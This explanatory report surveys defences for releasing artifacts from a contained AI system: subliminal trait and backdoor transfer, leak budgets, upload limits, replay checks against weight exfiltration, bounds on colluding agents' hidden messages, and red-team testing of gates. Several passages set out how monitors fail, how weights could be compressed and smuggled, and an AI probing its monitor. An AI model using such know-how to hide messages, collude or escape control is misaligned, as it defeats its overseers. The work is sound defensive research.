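In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts describe SALVE, a program that looks for an instruction that would make the model likely to write the suspect dataset. SALVE first finds a list of numbers that works like an instruction, then asks the model to put it into words. It tries many wordings, one sentence at a time, and keeps those that predict the data best. On datasets of number lists, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that did not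 ask the model to put the instruction into words failed in every run.

SALVE also found traits in datasets that had not changed a student's behaviour. The traits appeared when the researchers changed how the student trained. A dataset that seems harmless under one kind of training may therefore transmit a trait under another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student they examined, using only that student's weights.

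Once operators know the trait, they can limit it during training. Liu and colleagues penalise the student whenever it moves too far in the trait's direction. When the student was trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, the penalty reduced its share of misaligned answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

### A student with a different base model

The simplest defence is to train a student from a different model family than the teacher's, and it works well for narrow data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student based on Nemotron, an unrelated model, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. The student counted correctly 9.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for a student of an ordinary teacher. Direct training on counting examples raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so the model was capable of learning the skill.

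The defence is less reliable for broad data. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues showing that traits passed between different models when the questions covered many subjects. The preference pairs chosen by Aden-Ali and colleagues also worked across model families. Liu and colleagues found that transfer was much weaker between models than within one model, but still sometimes occurred.

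Changing the base model is also least practical in the riskiest cases. A company that uses a contained system's data to train that system's successor will often want to start from the same or a closely related model. If the gate's operators release the data publicly, they can't control which model someone trains on it.

### Skills, backdoors and larger models

The authors of the Nature study acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Dubiński and colleagues have since tested more complicated ones.

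| What the teacher did | Student | Comparison | What the student trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training | 11,000 written answers |
| Answered in French after a female name | 23.5% in French | 0.0% after a male name | Probabilities for 90,000 number lists |
| Answered in French after a female name | Up to 17.0% in French | 0.0% after a male name | 4.5 million number lists |
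| Cheated at chess | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training | Probabilities for 100,000 number lists |

The French test amounts to a harmless backdoor. The student had to learn both the behaviour and its trigger from lists that contained neither names nor French.

Where the table mentions probabilities, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain much more information than the token the teacher chose. Without them, the backdoor needed 50 times as many lists to transfer, and the ability to imitate a random network did not transfer at all. A gate can therefore reduce the risk by releasing only the finished text, although that would not have stopped the letter counting.

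These tests are still artificial. In some, the researchers trained only certain parts of the model, which strengthened the effect but is not normal practice. Dubiński and colleagues used simpler substitutes for the complex traits that matter most for safety, such as a secret loyalty that a model shows only when it can act on it, because those traits are hard to produce and measure. They also did not test the larger and more varied datasets that companies use, and such datasets might strengthen the transfer.

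*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can acquire a trait similar to its teacher's more strongly than it acquires the teacher's trait itself, so a test for the exact trait may miss the effect. Traits can also pass through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers and a judge model's scores acquired the judge's trait. If a contained system grades another model's work, the grades need the same caution as a dataset.

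How the effect changes with model size is unclear. Dubiński and colleagues used open models with up to 35 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1. The experiments on these models also differ in traits, data and training methods, so comparing their results would not show whether larger models are more susceptible.

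## Limiting the total across many releases and testing the checks

If a gate lets through at most 10 hidden bits per artifact, the contained AI system could still send up to 5,000 bits across 500 artifacts, enough for 625 characters of text. A receiver who keeps every artifact can put the pieces together, just as two safe short answers can combine into a dangerous one.

### Keeping a running total

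Let S be the secret and Y₁, …, Y_T the releases in order. The receiver learns

I(S; Y₁, …, Y_T) = Σ I(S; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}),

where each term is what release t adds for someone who already has the earlier ones. If release t can add at most b_t bits, the total cannot exceed b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proves a version of this for messages between AI agents. It holds even if the agents plan each message in the light of the earlier ones.

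An operator can set a budget for hidden information and subtract the most that each release could carry. Suppose the budget is 1,000 bits. A decision tree chosen from 10^12 good ones uses about 40 bits, a program that a formatting tool has reduced to 256 possible versions uses 8, and verdicts on 20 theorems use up to 20. That leaves 932 bits. If the next artifact could carry more than that, the operator has to clean it further or refuse it.

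Each entry has to be an upper bound, so the method works only for artifacts whose free choices someone can count. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with its 175,187 files, would have used up this budget 175 times over, even at a low estimate of one free two-way choice per file. Separate budgets for separate receivers are safe only if the receivers can't compare what they got. Copies of the same contained system should share one budget, because each could send a different part of the same secret.

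### Upload limits for model weights

A service that answers millions of people could never keep to 1,000 bits, but a much looser limit can still protect the model's weights because they are so large. A thief would need the weights to run the model, and so would a contained system that tried to copy itself to another machine.

An upload limit caps the amount of data that leaves a group of computers, whatever the data contains. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however clever the attack. The limit doesn't protect most secrets, such as passwords or emails, because they are small enough to fit within it.

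*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, set out a detailed plan in February 2024. Several independent devices would count everything sent over the outgoing cables, which would be physically unable to carry the weights quickly. The count would have to allow for side channels such as the timing of messages. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, saw about a 25 per cent chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. He put the weaker claim, that limits and compression would be a useful line of defence, at about 60 per cent.

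In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind. Its security systems can block traffic when unusually heavy use suggests that somebody is stealing weights. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed.

The limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need, and this is the main difficulty. The forum post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* guesses that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB (1,000 GB) of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 TB. A limit at that level would delay a thief by one day. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a tighter limit. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, the best lossless method in the post shrank the text to 9 per cent of its original size, which would lengthen the delay to about ten days.

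Smaller secrets get much less protection. The post considers a company that runs a public model with a private 100 MB add-on and sends out 1 GB a day. At that rate, the whole add-on could leak in 2.4 hours.

### Replaying the model's output

Most of the traffic that customers need is text written by the model, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tried to reduce how much a thief could hide in each answer. They assume an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and can change anything it sends to users. Their defence reruns the model on a trusted machine and checks whether it would have written the same answer.

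This is possible because the randomness in a language model's answers is artificial. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed should therefore produce the same text. The check has three steps:

1. A separate system records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
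2. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model replays a random selection of the records.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from the replay.

The trusted machine reads the prompt and the recorded answer in a single pass to get the model's probabilities at every position, then checks each token against the seed. Reading the answer is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it again, and it prevents one harmless difference from changing everything after it.

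### Harmless variation

Even an honest server doesn't reproduce every token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add in different orders, and so can the same chip when it handles a different number of requests. In models that send each token to a few specialised parts, a tiny difference can also change which parts process the token.

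Rinberg and colleagues gave OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. There was only one continuation at about 95 per cent of the points in the resulting texts, and two at most of the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, run on the researchers' own equipment, the figure for a single continuation was 99.8 per cent.

The check has to allow for this noise without allowing much else. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "big" if it is below 0.600 and "large" if it is between 0.600 and 0.900. If the draw is 0.601, a slight shift in the probabilities could change the word from "large" to "big", so the check should accept both. If the draw is 0.300, an honest server would almost certainly have written "big", so "large" is suspicious even though it would fit the sentence.

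For each token i at position t, the trusted machine estimates the likelihood L_t(i) that an honest server with that seed would have produced it. It accepts the tokens in the set

A_t = {i : L_t(i) ≥ τ},

where τ is a threshold that the operators choose. An attacker who uses only accepted tokens can send at most

Σ log2 |A_t| bits,

where |A_t| is the number of tokens in the set. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, with one acceptable choice at 980 positions and two at the other 20. It can hide at most 20 bits. If the attacker could freely choose every token from a vocabulary of 131,072, the answer could hide 17,000.

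The estimate is imperfect. With the largest model, it gave about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens the maximum suspicion rating. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a middle category for tokens that fail the likelihood test but are among the model's top few choices before sampling. If the cut-off is the top eight, each of these tokens adds at most 3 bits to the bound, and only tokens outside the top eight count as dangerous.

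### The 200-day result

The researchers tested four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could otherwise carry.

The paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives the false-alarm rate as 0.01 per cent in its list of results, but as 10⁻², or 1 per cent, in its abstract. The rate is per token, so about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at the lower rate, and more than 99 per cent would at the higher rate. Either way, operators need a rule for combining alarms across many tokens, which the paper leaves to them.

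With 1,000 GB of traffic a day, an attacker who could use all of it would need one day to send 1 TB of weights. An attacker who could use only 0.5 per cent of it would send 5 GB a day and need 200 days. By then the company may have caught the attacker or replaced the model.

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, because further training can repair the damage. Their main test achieved 16 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They base the figure of 100 on how well larger models' weights survived compression.

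| Hidden data per day | 1 TB of weights | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times | One-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes | Under a second |
| 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days | Under a second |

In a simple model by Brown and colleagues, the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 per cent, the thief succeeds 13 per cent of the time over 200 days, 88 per cent over 12.5 days and 98 per cent over 2 days. A company that relies on slowing thieves down therefore also needs a good chance of noticing them.

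The last column of the table matters most for the gate of a contained system. At 0.5 per cent, 200 kilobytes of ordinary text can hide one kilobyte. That is enough for 1,000 characters, and is many times the size of an encryption key. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs to smuggle out only the key.

### What replay cannot catch

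Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their method does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Replay on a trusted copy of the model can catch a tampered server because the server's output differs from what the model would have written. If the model itself chooses words that carry a message, the trusted copy will choose the same words, and the check will pass.

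For a contained AI system, replay can therefore confirm that an artifact came from the expected model and that nobody changed it on the way. This is useful if the system might have taken control of the software around it. Replay provides no evidence about what the model put into the artifact, which the operators may also want to know.

The bound against a tampered server also holds only if the log is complete, the trusted machine works as intended, nobody outside can predict which answers it will check, and the attacker does not control the seed. A server that could try 1,024 seeds and choose which answer to send would pass on 10 bits, and the replay would still match. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could find prompts that create unusually many acceptable choices.

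However, the bound applies even if the receiver knows the seed and has an exact copy of the model's probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller, and they prove tighter bounds for a receiver who doesn't have the seed.

Random checks work best against a slow leak spread over many answers. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data, about 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. Random checks would probably miss a message hidden in a single answer, so a gate that releases only a few artifacts a week should replay all of them.

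### Certified bounds on messages between agents

Tailor deals with the harder case in which the sender wants to leak. Two AI agents secretly work together while exchanging messages for a legitimate task. A small checking program between them rejects any message that breaks a fixed set of rules. Each message, including its metadata and any instructions to tools, must be in canonical form. It must also follow from the recorded history, use public random numbers to settle ties, and come with a proof that the sender followed the procedure.

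For T accepted messages M₁, …, M_T, the bound is

I(S; M₁, …, M_T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Z_t | C_t) + Σ r_t.

Here S is what the agents are hiding, A is the information they are allowed to share, and R is the public random numbers. Z_t is the structured content from which the software produces message t, and C_t consists of A, R and the earlier messages. The last term, r_t, allows for anything the rules don't fully control, such as timing and effects on the outside environment.

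The theorem assumes that these other channels carry no more than r_t bits. This allowance is the weak point because the operators have to supply it. If they allow 0.1 bits for timing but the agents can send 3, the certificate is wrong even though the mathematics is right. The theorem also assumes that no message can bypass the checker.

The bound is also not necessarily small. Tailor proves that agents who can pick freely among M remaining valid choices can send at least log2 M bits per message. With eight equally good plans, that is 3 bits per message, or 300 bits over 100 messages. The public random numbers can remove this freedom only if the rules identify the plans as equally good.

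The experiments are consistent with this. Tailor measured how much more often a decoder identified the agents' secret from their messages than the best blind guess would have. Under the most tightly controlled conditions, the decoder did no better than blind guessing. With open models on more varied tasks, its advantage was 2 percentage points when the agents were summarising, but about 35 when they were planning or negotiating.

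In a separate comparison of simpler defences, reviewing messages only afterwards left the decoder's average advantage at 31.5 points, the same as with no checks, while requiring a fixed format reduced it to zero. That comparison did not measure how much the proofs add, and they are slow. A message with a full proof took a median of 27.5 seconds. When the system proved only about one message in six, each of the others took less than a millisecond.

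The two bounds cover different dangers. Rinberg and colleagues measured how many tokens their check would accept, but they assumed that the model is not hiding anything. Tailor allows for agents that hide information, but operators have to estimate part of its bound. An operator could add either figure to a running total, provided they also record the assumptions behind it.

### Testing a gate with planted content

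A gate can also fail because of a software fault or a tired reviewer, which a theorem about its design can't rule out. Operators can test for such failures by planting known hidden content in some artifacts, mixing them with clean ones, and counting how many of the altered artifacts the gate misses. The reviewers should not know which artifacts are tests.

If the gate misses a fraction m of such artifacts, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is

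(1 − m)^n.

Suppose it catches all 300 in a test. With a true miss rate of 1 per cent, it would have done so only 4.9 per cent of the time. The operators can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the miss rate. In general, the bound after n trials with no misses is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
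| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent. The trials also have to be independent. If the testers make 300 artifacts by putting slightly different messages into the same ten programs, they learn much less than the table suggests.

The bound applies only to the kind of content the testers planted. For example, testers could have run thousands of trials on Anwar and colleagues' aggressive paraphraser using only messages hidden in formatting and wording, and reached a very reassuring figure that did not apply to messages hidden in meaning.

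A contained system can also look for whatever the testers left out, as Claude did when it practised against Anthropic's data monitor. Some of the planted content should therefore come from people or AI systems trying to beat the gate. Tailor used a program to search for better ways to leak while keeping the messages useful. The best strategy it found gave the decoder an advantage of 5 percentage points. This was one limited search, so a stronger attacker might do better.

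Two controls make the test results easier to trust. The testers should first confirm that the planted content works with the gate switched off, because catching a message that nobody could have read proves little. They should also count how many clean artifacts the gate refuses, because a gate could catch all the planted content simply by refusing everything.

Even a low miss rate adds up over many attempts. If the gate misses 1 per cent of artifacts with hidden content, a system that tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the operators stop using the system the first time the gate catches it, the chance falls to 1 per cent, because the system has to succeed on its first attempt.
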